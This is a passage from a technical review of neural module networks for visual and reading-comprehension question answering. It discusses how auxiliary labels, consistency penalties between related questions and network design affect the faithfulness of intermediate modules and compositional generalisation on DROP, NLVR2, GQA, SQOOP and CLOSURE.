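Here Aᵢⱼ is the weight that links word i of the paragraph to the j-th number in it, and only numbers within the 10-word window count towards the inner sum. If the word "goal" puts 0.2 of its weight on nearby numbers and the rest on numbers in other sentences, its term is −log 0.2 = 1.61. With 0.9 of the weight nearby, the term drops to 0.11. (A word with no number near it would make the logarithm infinite, so the code presumably skips such words.)

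This proximity loss raised the answer score from 57.3 to 73.1 when the text encoder was a GRU, a recurrent network trained from scratch. With BERT as the encoder, training diverged without the loss, and the score was 77.4 with it. All four runs also used rule-based labels for module outputs, so those labels were not enough by themselves.

Gupta and colleagues measured only answers, and unfaithful modules can still achieve a low loss. The loss does not specify which nearby number is the right one. One of their game reports has a player "getting a 1-yard TD run and Romo completing a 16-yard TD pass". Both numbers are within ten words of "run", and the loss is equally low for either. The loss also does not constrain which events `find` selects, so a `find` that returns only the longest field goal can still get a perfect proximity score. The assumption that the right number is near the event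 suits football reports, where the distance usually appears beside the score, but it would mislead the network in a sentence that lists six towns and then gives their populations "respectively".

### Labels for boxes, from another dataset

None of these design changes specifies which objects a module should return. Subramanian and colleagues took that information from GQA, a dataset of questions about everyday photographs whose objects people had already marked. Each question comes with a gold program. They used only existence questions that need just `find` and `filter`, such as "Are there any red cars?", and calculated what each module should return from the marked objects.

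They then labelled a detector box positive if its intersection over union with a correct box was above 0.75, and negative if it was below 0.25. Boxes in between got no label, so the network was not penalized for near misses. Each use of `find` or `filter` added −log p to the answer loss for every positive box and −log(1 − p) for every negative one. After this first stage, the network trained on NLVR2 with only true-or-false labels.

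| Photographs (NLVR2), after training on GQA boxes | Answer accuracy | F1, all modules | `find` | `filter` | `with-relation` | `relocate` | Precision, all modules | Recall, all modules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph-count | 69.6% | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Graph-count, other words hidden | 68.7% | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.66 |

The box labels raised Graph-count's score from 0.28 to 0.36 without lowering its accuracy. They helped more when the other words were hidden, raising the score from 0.33 to 0.47 and accuracy by 1.4 points. A plausible explanation is that training on GQA teaches `find[car]` to return every car, but the later training on NLVR2 rewards only right answers. If the vector for "car" still contains "red", `find` can drift back to returning red cars, and hiding the other words prevents this.

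The labels also helped `with-relation`, which had no labels of its own but receives its input from modules that did. `relocate` barely changed. Its score of 0.21 is far below its ceiling of 0.75 and also below the basic network's 0.27.

All the tests with box labels used Graph-count, so it is unknown whether labels alone would have been enough with the flexible Layer-count, which would matter to anyone unwilling to give up accuracy. The score of 0.47 is also only about half of the maximum possible with the proposed boxes, so a person who expects `find[dogs]` to return boxes around the dogs will still often be wrong.

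### Labels for numbers, from rules

DROP has no record of objects, so Gupta and colleagues wrote rules. For "How many yards was the longest touchdown?", they found every "touchdown" in the paragraph and assumed that the number closest to each one should be in the output of `find-num`. For "Which happened first?", they loosely matched the two events to the paragraph and took the closest dates. The rules covered 5% of their training questions and are noisy. As described, they would miss a touchdown written as "TD".

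The form of the loss matters here. If N*ᵥ is 1 for each number v that the rule picks out and 0 for the others, and Nᵥ is the weight that `find-num` gives it, the loss is

− Σᵥ N*ᵥ · log Nᵥ

This loss has a separate logarithm for each correct number, so it is lowest when all of them get equal weight. In the report with field goals of 22, 37 and 40 yards, an output with all its weight on 40 would have an infinite loss, even though it gives the right answer for the longest field goal. The proximity loss puts the sum inside the logarithm, so it can be low when all the weight is on a single nearby number.

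A label on `find-num` also constrains the module before it. If `find` returns only the 40-yard kick, `find-num` would have to produce 22 and 37 from an event they don't belong to, and the proximity loss penalises that when the kicks are far apart in the report. In tests by Subramanian and colleagues, labels for the outputs of `find-num` and `find-date` improved the score for those modules from 13.0 to 7.6 (lower is better), and `find` and `filter` improved by about as much without labels of their own.

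Answer scores hardly reflected any of this. In the 2019 network, the same kind of labels raised the answer score from 71.8 to 73.1 with the GRU and from 76.3 to 77.4 with BERT, an effect Gupta and colleagues called slight. In the 2020 network, the labels raised the answer score by 0.4 points but lowered the overall cross-entropy from 11.2 to 6.5, the best figure for text. Someone comparing the networks only by answer score might have decided that the labels weren't worth adding.

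Artificial data can also provide labels. To train `count`, Gupta and colleagues generated attention vectors of 200 to 600 positions, marked between zero and nine stretches of 5 to 15 positions each, added noise, and trained the module to return the number of stretches. This trains `count` directly on counting and needs no human annotation. Training on counting questions was still unstable, and the network scored 55.7 on them against 61.6 for MTMSN. Gupta and colleagues suspect that the feedback is too weak, because the answer 3 doesn't show which three events to count. Even a well-trained `count` depends on `find` to mark the right events.

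### A label for every step

If labels for two kinds of module help the rest, labelling every step should help more. *Meta Module Network for Compositional Visual Reasoning* (2019) had tried this on GQA. A program called the symbolic teacher ran each question's steps on the record of objects in the photograph, and each module learned to match the result. The training loss was

L = −log p(answer) + η · Σᵢ KL(γᵢ ‖ γ̂ᵢ)

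where γᵢ is the teacher's distribution over the boxes at step i, γ̂ᵢ is the distribution predicted from the module's output, KL measures how far apart they are, and η sets how much the steps count. Accuracy was 58.1% with η at 0, peaked at 60.4% with η at 0.5, and fell to 59.5% with η at 2.

Even with these labels, the module's first choice matched the teacher's box only 59% of the time on a small held-out set. The teacher's box was among its top two choices 73% of the time, and a random guess would be right 2% of the time. The step that moves from one object to a related one did worst, at 44%. The paper attributes these errors mainly to difficulty understanding the scene, so more labels of the same kind might not remove them.

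The labels are incomplete for steps that should return several objects, because the teacher marks only the first one in the list. If a step should return three dogs, a module that matched the teacher perfectly would return only one. The modules also pass each other long vectors, and a small extra network reads γ̂ᵢ from them. A correct reading shows that the right box can be recovered from the vector, but the vector may contain much else that the next module uses.

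*Multimodal Representations for Teacher-Guided Compositional Visual Reasoning* adds a second kind of guidance, which changes the modules' inputs. At each step in training, the next module randomly receives either the previous module's actual output or the correct one. The probability of receiving the correct one starts high and falls during training. In principle, this suits the problem. If `filter[red]` receives the correct output of `find`, which contains both the red and the blue car, it has to reject the blue car itself.

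With boxes matched one to one, the network reached 54.8% accuracy on GQA when trained with correct inputs alone, 59.8% with a loss on each step's output alone, and 63.0% with both. Correct inputs alone do badly because when a module gets the correct input instead of an earlier module's output, the error on the final answer can't propagate back to the earlier modules. Those modules learn little until the random choice of input starts to favour real outputs.

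The only evidence about the steps in that 2023 paper is a handful of pictures, so the gain in accuracy does not show a gain in faithfulness. The network also takes its word and box vectors from LXMERT, which has seen the whole question, so information from the hidden words can still reach the modules, which hiding them was meant to prevent. With fastText word vectors, which are the same in every sentence, and ordinary box features, the best accuracy was only 51.1%, compared with 63.2% for LXMERT.

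### Getting by with fewer labels

Labelling every step is feasible on GQA because people had already described its photographs in detail and a generator wrote the programs. Few other datasets offer this. *A Neurosymbolic Agent System for Compositional Visual Reasoning* (2025) lists module networks' need for gold programs or strong annotation as a drawback, and notes that recent systems instead call models trained elsewhere.

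Research on reasoning shortcuts gives some idea of how many labels a model needs if nothing else constrains it. In the 2023 analysis by Marconato and colleagues, a concept label fixes what the model reports for one combination of concepts and leaves the others free. In the example with two bits, where the answer is whether they differ, 16 tables of reported bits fit the answers. Labeling the input 00 leaves 8 tables, also labeling 11 leaves 4, and all four inputs must be labeled before only the correct table remains. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2023) likewise finds that the number of labels needed grows linearly with the number of possible combinations. For 36 boxes that are each either selected or not, there are 2³⁶ combinations, about 69 billion.

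A `find` that applies the same test to every box needs far fewer labels than that, because what it learns from one box carries over to the others. The 2023 paper predicts that the best results will come from combining a few well-chosen labels with restrictions on the model, especially ones that keep concepts separate. The NLVR2 results fit this prediction, since box labels helped most when the design also kept the words separate.

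Some remedies need no labels. One is to make the model rebuild its input from its concepts, so that it cannot assign the same concepts to two different inputs. In the two-bit example, this leaves 4 of the 16 tables. The model can no longer output 00 for both 00 and 11, but it can still swap them. This is hard to apply to a module network because the output of `find[dogs]` describes only a small part of the photograph, so little can be rebuilt from it. *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) reports that such methods reduce the number of shortcuts, particularly in combination, but do not prevent them in every application, while dense concept labels can prevent them but are expensive. In the August 2026 revision of their survey, Marconato and colleagues still describe finding an effective remedy without significant annotation costs as an open problem.

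Prototypes are one attempt to reduce the number of labels needed. A prototype model classifies an input by its distance from a stored representative of each class, which a handful of labelled examples can define. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) combined prototypes with several neuro-symbolic models and reports that they helped each model avoid shortcuts. On sums of handwritten digits, the combined models identified digits that had no labels and still got the sums right, whereas the rival method abductive learning lost much of its score on the sums. These tasks have a short, fixed list of concepts, such as ten digits, but `find` has to work for any noun that a sentence writer chooses, and a prototype for "safety pin" requires a labelled example of one.

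## Can consistency between related questions replace labels for the steps?

In the field-goal example, `find` can be wrong and still lead to three right answers because it may return a different set of kicks for the longest, shortest and counting questions. Gupta and colleagues (2021) tried to prevent these differences without labelling any step. They collected pairs of questions that share a step, such as "What was the shortest field goal?" and "How many field goals were scored?", and penalised the network when its two outputs for that step differed.

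The programs for these two questions are `find-num(find-min-num(find[field goal]))` and `count(find[field goals])`. In both, `find` should mark every field goal in the report. The penalty encourages the two `find` outputs to agree, but it does not specify which words they should mark.

### The penalty

Write p for the weights that `find` puts on the words of the paragraph when it runs for one question, and q for its weights when it runs for the other. The penalty is

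KL(p ‖ q) + KL(q ‖ p), where KL(p ‖ q) = Σᵢ pᵢ · log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

The penalty is zero when the two outputs are identical and grows as they move apart. They can differ even when the words are the same, because BERT's vectors for "field goal" depend on the rest of the question. In the earlier report, with field goals of 22, 37 and 40 yards each treated as a single position, `find` puts 0.98 of its weight on the 22-yard kick and 0.01 on each of the others for the question about the shortest one. For the counting question, it gives each kick a third. The two terms round to 0.99 and 1.98, and the penalty is 2.96. Training pulls each output towards the other without treating either as correct.

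The penalty also offsets a bias described earlier. With a soft `find-max-num` and `find-min-num`, the unfaithful `find` made all three answers about twice as probable as the faithful one did, which lowers the answer loss by about 0.70. Gupta and colleagues added the penalty to the other losses, so on these figures the penalty for a single inconsistent pair is about four times as large as the reduction in answer loss from being unfaithful.

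### Three sources of pairs

Some pairs already exist in DROP, because each paragraph has several questions. Gupta and colleagues searched for questions about the same paragraph whose programs both apply `find` to matching phrases. They counted two phrases as matching if their BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity in meaning, exceeded 0.6 and they named the same entities, so "Jay Feely's field goal" does not match "Janikowski's field goal". The search found 7,018 pairings for 6,039 questions.

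Templates produced partner questions for 10,882 questions. A question about the longest touchdown gets the partner "What were the touchdowns?", with the program `spans(find[touchdowns])`, which returns the words that `find` marks. For a question that compares two events or asks for the time between them, a template produces a "When did …" question about each event. Another template replaces "longest" with "shortest" and changes the program's module to match.

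The remaining pairs came from BART, a language model that Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned to write a question for a given answer. They picked ten numbers and dates at random in a passage, had the model write a question for each, and kept those that shared a `find` with a DROP question. For example, a question about how far the non-Hispanic White share of a population fell between 1990 and 2010 got the partner "What percentage of the population was non-Hispanic Whites in 2010?" This produced 2,632 questions, none about football. Given a report with several touchdown passes and the answer 3, the model tended to write "How many yards was the TD pass?", which has several correct answers.

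The added questions need no answers, because the penalty compares only `find` outputs. Training can therefore use "What were the field goals?" without its correct answer, which would be a label for `find`.

### Results on DROP

Gupta and colleagues used 23,215 DROP questions that their modules could express, with 18,299 for training and 2,456 for testing. They used no labels for module outputs, not even the rule-based ones from 2019. All the networks received gold programs in training but had to predict their own in the test.

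| Network | Training questions with a partner | Test F1 on answers |
|---|---|---|
| Module network, no pairs | – | 70.3 |
| Pairs found in DROP | 6,039 | 71.0 |
| Pairs from templates | 10,882 | 72.3 |
| Pairs from the question generator | 2,079 | 71.2 |
| All pairs | all of the above | 73.5 |
| MTMSN, without modules | – | 72.8 |

The 3.2-point gain from using all the pairs is statistically significant. The lead over MTMSN is uncertain, because a score on 2,456 questions has a standard error of nearly a point and the two models' validation scores were nearly the same, at 66.3 and 66.2.

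The module outputs changed far more than the answers did. The table gives cross-entropy scores, for which lower is better.

| Modules | No pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 46.3 | 13.0 |
| `find` | 14.3 | 4.4 |
| `filter` | 21.0 | 5.7 |
| `find-num`, `find-date` | 30.6 | 8.3 |
| `find-max-num`, `find-min-num` | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| `project` (the new name for `relocate`) | 0.9 | 1.4 |

The penalty applied only to `find`, but `filter`, `find-num` and `find-date` improved about as much, probably because they work on the output of `find`. `project`, which no question pair constrained, got slightly worse. Assuming it has one span to mark, its typical weight on the right words fell from about 41% to about 25%. The paper does not discuss this change.

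It is still unclear whether pairs of related questions can replace labels for module outputs, because Gupta and colleagues did not train the same network with such labels. Labels in the 2020 study lowered a similar score from 11.2 to 6.5, but on different questions and a different scale.

### Why longest, shortest and counting questions are all needed

To see where the improvement came from, Gupta and colleagues trained on only three kinds of question (longest, shortest and counting) and varied which kinds they paired with template questions.

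| Kinds with partners | F1, all questions | F1, longest and shortest | F1, counting | Faithfulness, lower is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.4 | 82.1 | 36.2 | 110.4 |
| Longest, shortest | 60.9 | 85.5 | 39.7 | 56.5 |
| Longest, counting | 60.8 | 81.4 | 43.0 | 99.2 |
| All three | 71.1 | 85.4 | 58.8 | 25.9 |

Nearly all of the gain in answers is on counting questions. The network without pairs was already good at the other two kinds.

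Pairing "longest" and "shortest" questions with related questions halves the faithfulness score, where lower is better. However, a `find` output that works for both questions in a pair may still leave out a relevant event, such as the 37-yard kick. Counting questions benefit little because this version does not pair them with other questions.

The row for longest and counting is more surprising because faithfulness barely changed. If `count` were exact, one shared `find` output could give the answer 3 only by containing all three field goals, so this combination should have been the best of the two-way ones. Gupta and colleagues explain that the network can satisfy the penalty by returning only the longest field goal for both the original question and its partner, "What were the field goals?" If a report has no counting question, nothing in its training data contradicts this.

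Even when training includes the counting question, a trained `count` probably allows `find` to stay wrong. Suppose `find` gives the 40-yard kick 0.90 and the other two 0.05 each, for every question about the report. The consistency penalty is zero because the weights are the same each time. With three imagined draws, `find-max-num` gives 40 yards a probability of 0.999, against 0.70 if the weights were equal. A `count` that simply counted the clearly marked kicks would return 1, and the wrong answer would push `find` to mark the others. A trained `count` can learn that one strong peak and two faint ones mean 3, and then `find` gets no correction. This is an inference from how the modules work, since Gupta and colleagues did not compare a trained `count` with an exact one.

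Adding the question that asks for the shortest closes most of this gap. With the same weights, `find-min-num` would give 22 yards a probability of only 0.14. But weights of 0.48, 0.04 and 0.48 give both the longest and the shortest answer a probability of 0.86, which is still higher than with equal weights. This may partly explain why the score stopped at 25.9, though even a perfect `find` would not score zero.

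### When there are no gold programs

To apply the penalty, one must know which questions share a step. Gupta and colleagues get this from annotated programs, some produced by handwritten rules and the rest from crowd workers' decompositions. These programs cover about a quarter of DROP. The other questions would need programs before they could be paired, and a pair based on a wrong program would train `find` to match the wrong output.

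A companion paper, *Enforcing Consistency in Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing* (Gupta, Singh and Gardner, 2021), deals with missing programs by applying the consistency idea to the programs themselves. It uses NLVR, the predecessor of NLVR2, in which each image is a simple drawing with a structured record. The program's functions run exactly on these records, so only the program can be wrong. Many wrong programs happen to be true of a drawing.

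Take "There is a yellow object above a black object" and "There are 2 boxes with a yellow object above a black object". The shared phrase should become the same piece of program in both. For a candidate program z of the first sentence x, the parser's extra reward is

C = Σ_z′ p(z′ | x′) · S(z, z′)

Here z′ runs over the programs for the second sentence x′ that give the right answers, and p is the parser's probability for each, renormalised over the parser's shortlist. S is the F1 overlap between the parts of the two programs that the shared phrase produced. A part counts as produced by the phrase if the parser put at least 0.6 of its attention on the phrase while generating that part.

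Before this could work, the researchers had to redesign the programming language. The old one translated "items of at least two different colors" into one function when the sentence was about the whole image and another when it was about a box, so even correct programs for related sentences did not match. On the public test set, the share of sentences judged correctly for all four of their drawings rose from 61.3% to 69.6% with the new language alone, and to 71.0% with the reward as well, so most of the gain came from the redesign. To build the pairs, the researchers also had to pick out eleven groups of equivalent phrases by eye.

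*Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing with Execution-based Spurious Program Filtering* (2023) later reported a higher score on NLVR without relying on related sentences. It runs the candidate programs for a sentence, compares their results, and discards the outliers by majority vote. This fails if most of the candidates are wrong in the same way, and the paper notes that it does not help when there are few candidates.

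### Consistent programs, regions and answers

Whitehead, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Lexical Perturbations for Consistent Visual Question Answering*, had already trained module networks, including the 2018 stack network, on pairs of reworded questions about photographs. "Are the buildings tall?" and "Are the buildings short?" should use the same modules in the same order, so they trained the parser's weights over the modules to agree at each step. They report markedly more consistent answers. Their method deliberately leaves the attention maps unconstrained, so `find` could return different buildings for the two questions without penalty. This makes it nearly the reverse of the paired penalty on DROP.

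*SQuINTing at VQA Models* (2020) comes closer to constraining the steps. It links a harder question to the simple questions about visible content that it depends on. Its loss encourages the model to use the image regions that matter for the simple questions when answering the harder one. The model has no program, so it has no named steps to check.

Other methods compare answers. Jing, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Maintaining Reasoning Consistency in Compositional Visual Question Answering*, noticed models that answered "yes" to whether there were elephants to the right of the white bird and "no" to whether there was any bird. Their network answers such sub-questions at intermediate points of its reasoning about the main question, and pays a penalty of

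max(log p(main answer) − log p(sub-answer), 0)

where both probabilities are those of the correct answers. With 0.9 for the main answer and 0.3 for the sub-answer, the penalty is 1.10. With 0.3 for both it is zero, so this loss too is satisfied by a network that is consistently wrong. A second loss trains the sub-answers directly, and it needs their correct values. Jing and colleagues generated more than 350,000 training sub-questions from GQA's gold programs and records of objects, and describe answering them as intermediate supervision. Their method is thus partly a way of labelling steps.

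On the sub-question dataset, labels seem to work better than consistency. *Detection-based Intermediate Supervision for Visual Question Answering* (2023) reports that a network trained on labelled intermediate results, with the sub-questions as extra data, beat the best earlier model with a consistency loss, which appears to come from the researchers who built the dataset. The two networks differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels.

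Training on related questions can also help models that produce no intermediate steps. Dua, Dasigi and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Instance Bundles for Reading Comprehension*, started with questions such as which of two plant genera has more species, generated the opposite question by rule, and trained a T5 model to prefer the question that fits a given answer over its opposite. On comparison questions from HotpotQA, F1 was 77.9 with ordinary training, 80.7 when the new questions were simply added to the training data, and 84.3 when the model was trained to prefer the matching question. This kind of training depends on good pairs, whether it compares steps or answers. On Quoref, a dataset without such close pairs, they built contrasts from the model's own alternative answers, most of which were garbled versions of its first choice, and F1 rose only from 84.8 to 85.0.

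Agreement among answers is weak evidence about the steps. *Measuring Compositional Consistency for Video Question Answering* (2022) split 2.3 million questions about videos into sub-questions and found that three leading models of the time often contradicted themselves, and often answered the main question correctly after getting a step it depends on wrong.

*Two Failures of Self-Consistency in the Multi-Step Reasoning of LLMs* (2023) replaces part of an expression with a language model's own answer to that part and checks whether the final answer stays the same. If a model computes 3 × 4 as 12, it should give the same result for (3 × 4) + 5 and 12 + 5. *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws* (2025) fine-tunes a reasoning model on pairs of questions together with a third question that joins them. It uses only written reasoning that ends in the right answer for each of the three, but faulty reasoning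 can also meet this condition.

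## Do networks with more faithful modules answer new questions better?

A module that does only its own job should work in any program that calls it. If `find[field goal]` returns every field goal, a network can count them, take the longest or take the shortest, even if that combination of steps never occurred in training. Researchers have therefore expected faithful modules to help networks answer questions that need new combinations of steps, an ability called compositional generalisation. In tests so far, more faithful networks did no better on questions about photographs, but they did much better on some kinds of DROP question.

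### Photographs: no gain

Subramanian and colleagues divided the NLVR2 examples in three ways, so that each time the test programs differed in kind from the training programs.

| Programs in training | Programs in the test |
|---|---|
| Length of at most 7 | Length above 7 |
| At most one `filter` | At least two `filter` modules |
| Never `filter` and `with-relation` together | Always both |

Two more faithful networks, one with Sum-count and the other with Graph-count, hidden words and box labels, generalised no better than the basic network, which tended to do best.

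Subramanian and colleagues report this result without scores, so it is hard to interpret. The basic network was already 2.5 points more accurate than the most faithful one on ordinary questions, so it would still have come first if all the networks had lost the same amount on the new programs. The result is therefore evidence against a large benefit from faithfulness, but it doesn't show that unfaithful modules transfer better.

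### DROP: from the longest to the shortest

A text experiment in the same paper had the opposite outcome. Subramanian and colleagues trained the text network on questions that need a maximum or a greater-than comparison, and tested it on questions that need a minimum or a less-than comparison. They supplied gold programs throughout. The network scored 32.3 F1 without labels for module outputs and 78.3 with them.

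The field-goal example suggests why the gap is so large. Suppose `find`, trained only on questions about the longest kick, puts 0.98 of its weight on the 40-yard field goal and 0.01 on each of the other two. For a question about the shortest kick, `find-min-num` gives the correct 22 yards a probability of 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%. If `find` had weighted all three kicks equally, the probability would be 70%. The fault does no harm in training but leads to wrong answers on the new questions. The basic network may have scored as high as 32.3 because less-than questions usually name two events, so each `find` has only one event to return.

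On the ordinary development questions, the same kind of label had raised the answer score by only 0.4 points, so almost all of its benefit was on questions unlike the training ones. However, this split is about as favourable to faithful modules as possible, because swapping maximum for minimum exposes the fault that the labels correct. The labels also teach the network to match numbers to events, which would help on new questions whether or not `find` became more faithful.

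### DROP: new combinations after paired training

In 2021, Gupta and colleagues tested their consistency penalty on two kinds of program that they had kept out of training.

The complex-arithmetic test contains additions and subtractions whose inputs take further steps to find. One question asks for the difference between the highest and lowest amounts of arsenic in drinking water that researchers have linked to skin cancer. The training questions included only additions and subtractions of two numbers that the network could look up directly.

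The filter-argmax test contains questions that filter events before taking the largest or smallest, such as "Who scored the shortest touchdown in the first half?" A `find` module that returns only the shortest touchdown of the whole game fails on this question if that touchdown came in the second half, because `filter` removes it and leaves nothing.

| F1 on answers | Complex arithmetic: familiar programs | New programs | New programs, gold program given | Filter-argmax: familiar programs | New programs | New programs, gold program given |
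|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTMSN, without modules | 67.3 | 44.1 | – | 67.5 | 59.3 | – |
| Module network | 64.3 | 29.5 | 42.1 | 65.0 | 55.6 | 59.7 |
| Module network with consistency penalty | 67.2 | 47.2 | 54.7 | 65.5 | 62.3 | 71.5 |

Without the penalty, the module network did worse than MTMSN on both kinds of new program, so a modular design alone gave no advantage on the new combinations it was meant to handle. Here too, the penalty helped mostly on new questions, raising the score by 17.7 points on complex arithmetic and 6.7 on filter-argmax, but by at most 2.9 on the familiar programs.

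The lead over MTMSN is less certain. Gupta and colleagues warn that the test sets are quite small and that they can't rule out chance when the network predicts its own programs (p = 0.5). The lead is significant at p = 0.05 when the network receives gold programs, but that comparison is uneven because MTMSN had no such help.

Gold programs raised the penalised network's scores by 7.5 and 9.2 points, so parser errors accounted for that much of its shortfall on unfamiliar questions. The rest comes from the modules and the difficulty of the questions. Gupta and colleagues did not score the module outputs separately on these two test sets, so the link between faithfulness and transfer depends on the improvement they measured on other questions.

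### Must the right layout be given?

The DROP and NLVR2 experiments change many things at once. In *Systematic Generalization*, Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues (2018) built a much simpler test called SQOOP, which let them control which combinations a network saw. Each image shows five letters or digits, and each question asks whether one character is left of, right of, above or below another, as in "Is there a letter A left of a letter B?" The 36 characters and 4 relations give 36 × 35 × 4 = 5,040 questions.

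In the hardest version, each character on the left-hand side of a question is paired with only one character on the right. Training then covers 144 of the 5,040 questions, with a million images, and the test uses the other 4,896. A network that has learned separately what A, B and "left of" mean should answer all the test questions.

The module networks in this study use one module for each of the two characters and one for the relation. Bahdanau and colleagues connected them in three ways. In the tree layout, the character modules process the image separately, and the relation module combines their outputs. In the plain chain, the first character's module passes its output to the second character's module, which passes its own to the relation module. The third layout is the same chain, except that every module also receives the image.

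The tree network answered nearly every new question correctly in the hardest version. The plain chain did barely better than guessing, and still failed badly when each character had 18 partners in training. But it did well when training included all 5,040 questions, so accuracy on familiar questions would not have revealed the difference. Networks without modules fell in between, with average error rates of 13.7% for MAC and 34.7% for FiLM in the hardest version. The chain with the extra image input did about as well as these networks.

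The plain chain probably fails partly because its module for B receives only the output of the module for A, and can learn a response to that particular pair. In the tree, the module for B receives no information about A.

Bahdanau and colleagues then let training choose between the tree and the plain chain. The network gave the tree some probability p at the start and averaged the answers of both layouts:

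p(yes) = p(tree) · p(yes | tree) + p(chain) · p(yes | chain)

These are the reported averages over five runs on the hardest version of SQOOP. Find modules share weights across words and only rescale them for each word, while Residual modules have separate weights for each word.

| Module type | Probability of the tree at the start | After training | Errors on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | 0.1 | 0.00 | 47.5% |
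| Find | 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.8% |
| Find | 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.4% |
| Residual | 0.1 | 0.08 | 31.9% |
| Residual | 0.5 | 0.56 | 1.6% |
| Residual | 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.2% |

Training found the tree layout only when that layout started with a fair chance of being chosen. Bahdanau and colleagues point out that a starting probability of 0.1 is already generous, since a harder task would have exponentially many possible layouts. Training probably stays with the wrong layout because both layouts can fit the 144 training questions, so the answers provide little signal for switching.

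The network in the fifth row of the table made only 1.6% errors, although its structure was largely wrong, with a probability of 0.44 on the chain. When Bahdanau and colleagues ran the two layouts separately, the tree was right about 99% of the time and the chain about 60%. The tree has a weight of 0.56, so when it is confident, its answer prevails even if the chain is certain of the wrong answer. Someone who sampled a single layout from this network to explain an answer would get the chain 44% of the time.

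### Learning which word each module reads

In another experiment, the layout was fixed as a tree, but each module had to learn how much weight to put on each word. Ideally, one of the first two modules reads only the first character, X, and the other only the second, Y. Bahdanau and colleagues measured how close a network came to this with

κ = min over w in {X, Y} of max over m in {1, 2} of α(m, w) / (1 − α(m, R))

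where α(m, w) is the weight of module m on word w, and R is the relation word. Dividing by 1 − α(m, R) discounts any weight on the relation word. If module 1 puts 0.5 on X, 0.1 on Y and 0.4 on R, and module 2 does the same with X and Y exchanged, κ is 0.5 / 0.6, or about 0.83. If both modules read only X, κ is 0.

κ measures whether the modules receive the right inputs, so it is related to module-wise faithfulness. In the hardest version, where each character had only one partner in training, the networks averaged 27.2% errors, and the runs that generalised well had high κ. With two partners per character, nine runs out of ten were almost perfect, and many networks did well with a κ of only about 0.6. A high κ was essential when training covered very few combinations, but much less important after a small increase in variety.

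### New contexts for familiar phrases

SQOOP programs all have the same structure and differ only in their words. *CLOSURE* (Bahdanau, de Vries and colleagues, 2019) tested new arrangements of the functions themselves. Some CLEVR questions identify an object by comparing it with another, such as a cube "that is the same size as the brown cube". CLOSURE puts these matching phrases in seven contexts where they never appear in CLEVR, without changing the images. In one, the network must determine whether an object that is the same size as another is also the same colour as a third.

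The study compares the generic modules of Johnson and colleagues, which pass large blocks of features to each other, with a new design, Vector-NMN, whose modules pass a single vector. The table shows accuracy on each test after training on CLEVR alone.

| New context for the matching phrase | Generic modules, gold programs | Vector-NMN, gold programs | Vector-NMN, predicted programs | MAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
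| Contains a spatial phrase | 98.1% | 98.5% | 97.2% | 99.0% |
| Inside a spatial phrase | 79.3% | 98.7% | 97.3% | 76.8% |
| In a comparison | 90.7% | 98.5% | 95.3% | 65.3% |
| In a comparison with a spatial phrase | 91.2% | 98.4% | 94.4% | 66.2% |
| Joined by "or" to a simple phrase | 44.8% | 91.5% | 64.9% | 75.2% |
| Joined by "or" to a spatial phrase | 47.9% | 88.6% | 47.4% | 70.4% |
| Joined by "and" to a spatial phrase | 64.9% | 86.3% | 32.5% | 63.7% |

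Even with the right program, the generic modules lost accuracy in six of the seven tests. Bahdanau and colleagues suspected that the large blocks let the modules pass too much information to one another, and Vector-NMN's results support this. Their extra experiments suggest that the decisive change was the pooling step, which keeps only the largest value of each feature across the image.

However, although Vector-NMN transferred better, its steps were not more readable. A pooled vector has no positions, so readers can't overlay it on the image to see which objects a module selected. The study also measured only answers, and it is unknown whether Vector-NMN's modules are more faithful than the generic ones.

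The low scores with predicted programs came instead from the parser, which often wrote the wrong program for an unfamiliar question. Executing that program perfectly doesn't correct the error. Bahdanau and colleagues also tested NS-VQA, which turns the image into a list of objects and runs the program on it with exact rules. Its steps are as accurate as its object list, but it still scored only 33.3% on the "and" test.

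A few examples were often enough to correct the parser. After further training on 36 questions from each of the seven tests, without program labels, Vector-NMN reached its usual accuracy on six of them. The exception was again the "and" test, where accuracy stayed at 40.8% because the parser gave the right program such a low probability that the search never tried it. Accuracy on that test was 87.8% when the researchers supplied the programs. MAC, which doesn't use programs, reached 93.0% on it after the same training.

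Bahdanau and colleagues left open why the generic modules passed SQOOP but failed CLOSURE. One difference is that each module in SQOOP's tree always sends its output to the same kind of module, whereas in CLOSURE a module can receive input from a function that never preceded it in training. Any encoding that works only between modules paired in training then fails.

### How finely to divide the work

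*How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?* (D'Amario, Sasaki and Boix, 2021) examines how many different modules a network should have, which earlier studies had taken for granted. A network can share one set of weights across all sub-tasks, use one set for each group of related sub-tasks (such as all the colours), or use a separate set for each sub-task. It can make this choice separately for the encoder that processes the image, the modules in the middle, and the classifier that gives the answer. Most earlier networks used one encoder for all sub-tasks.

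D'Amario and colleagues made images of handwritten digits in 10 categories, 5 colours, 3 sizes and 3 lighting conditions, for a total of 450 combinations. They trained networks on some combinations and tested them on both those and new ones, always with gold programs. Every network scored close to 100% on familiar combinations. On new combinations, networks with a separate encoder for each group of sub-tasks did best, sometimes by about 15 points. Networks with a separate encoder for every sub-task did worse, and those with one encoder shared by all sub-tasks did worst. Training on ten times as many images of the same combinations brought no improvement in the two tasks where they tried it, so the variety of combinations mattered more than the number of images.

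They also changed Vector-NMN to use a separate encoder for each group and tested it on CLEVR-CoGenT, which restricts the colours of cubes and cylinders in training and swaps them in the test. Accuracy on the new colour combinations rose from 73.2% to 77.3%, while accuracy on familiar ones fell from 98.0% to 94.4%. On questions about an object's shape, accuracy rose from 40% to 52%, still not far above the 33% expected from guessing among three shapes. On questions that compare two shapes, accuracy fell from 89% to 79%.

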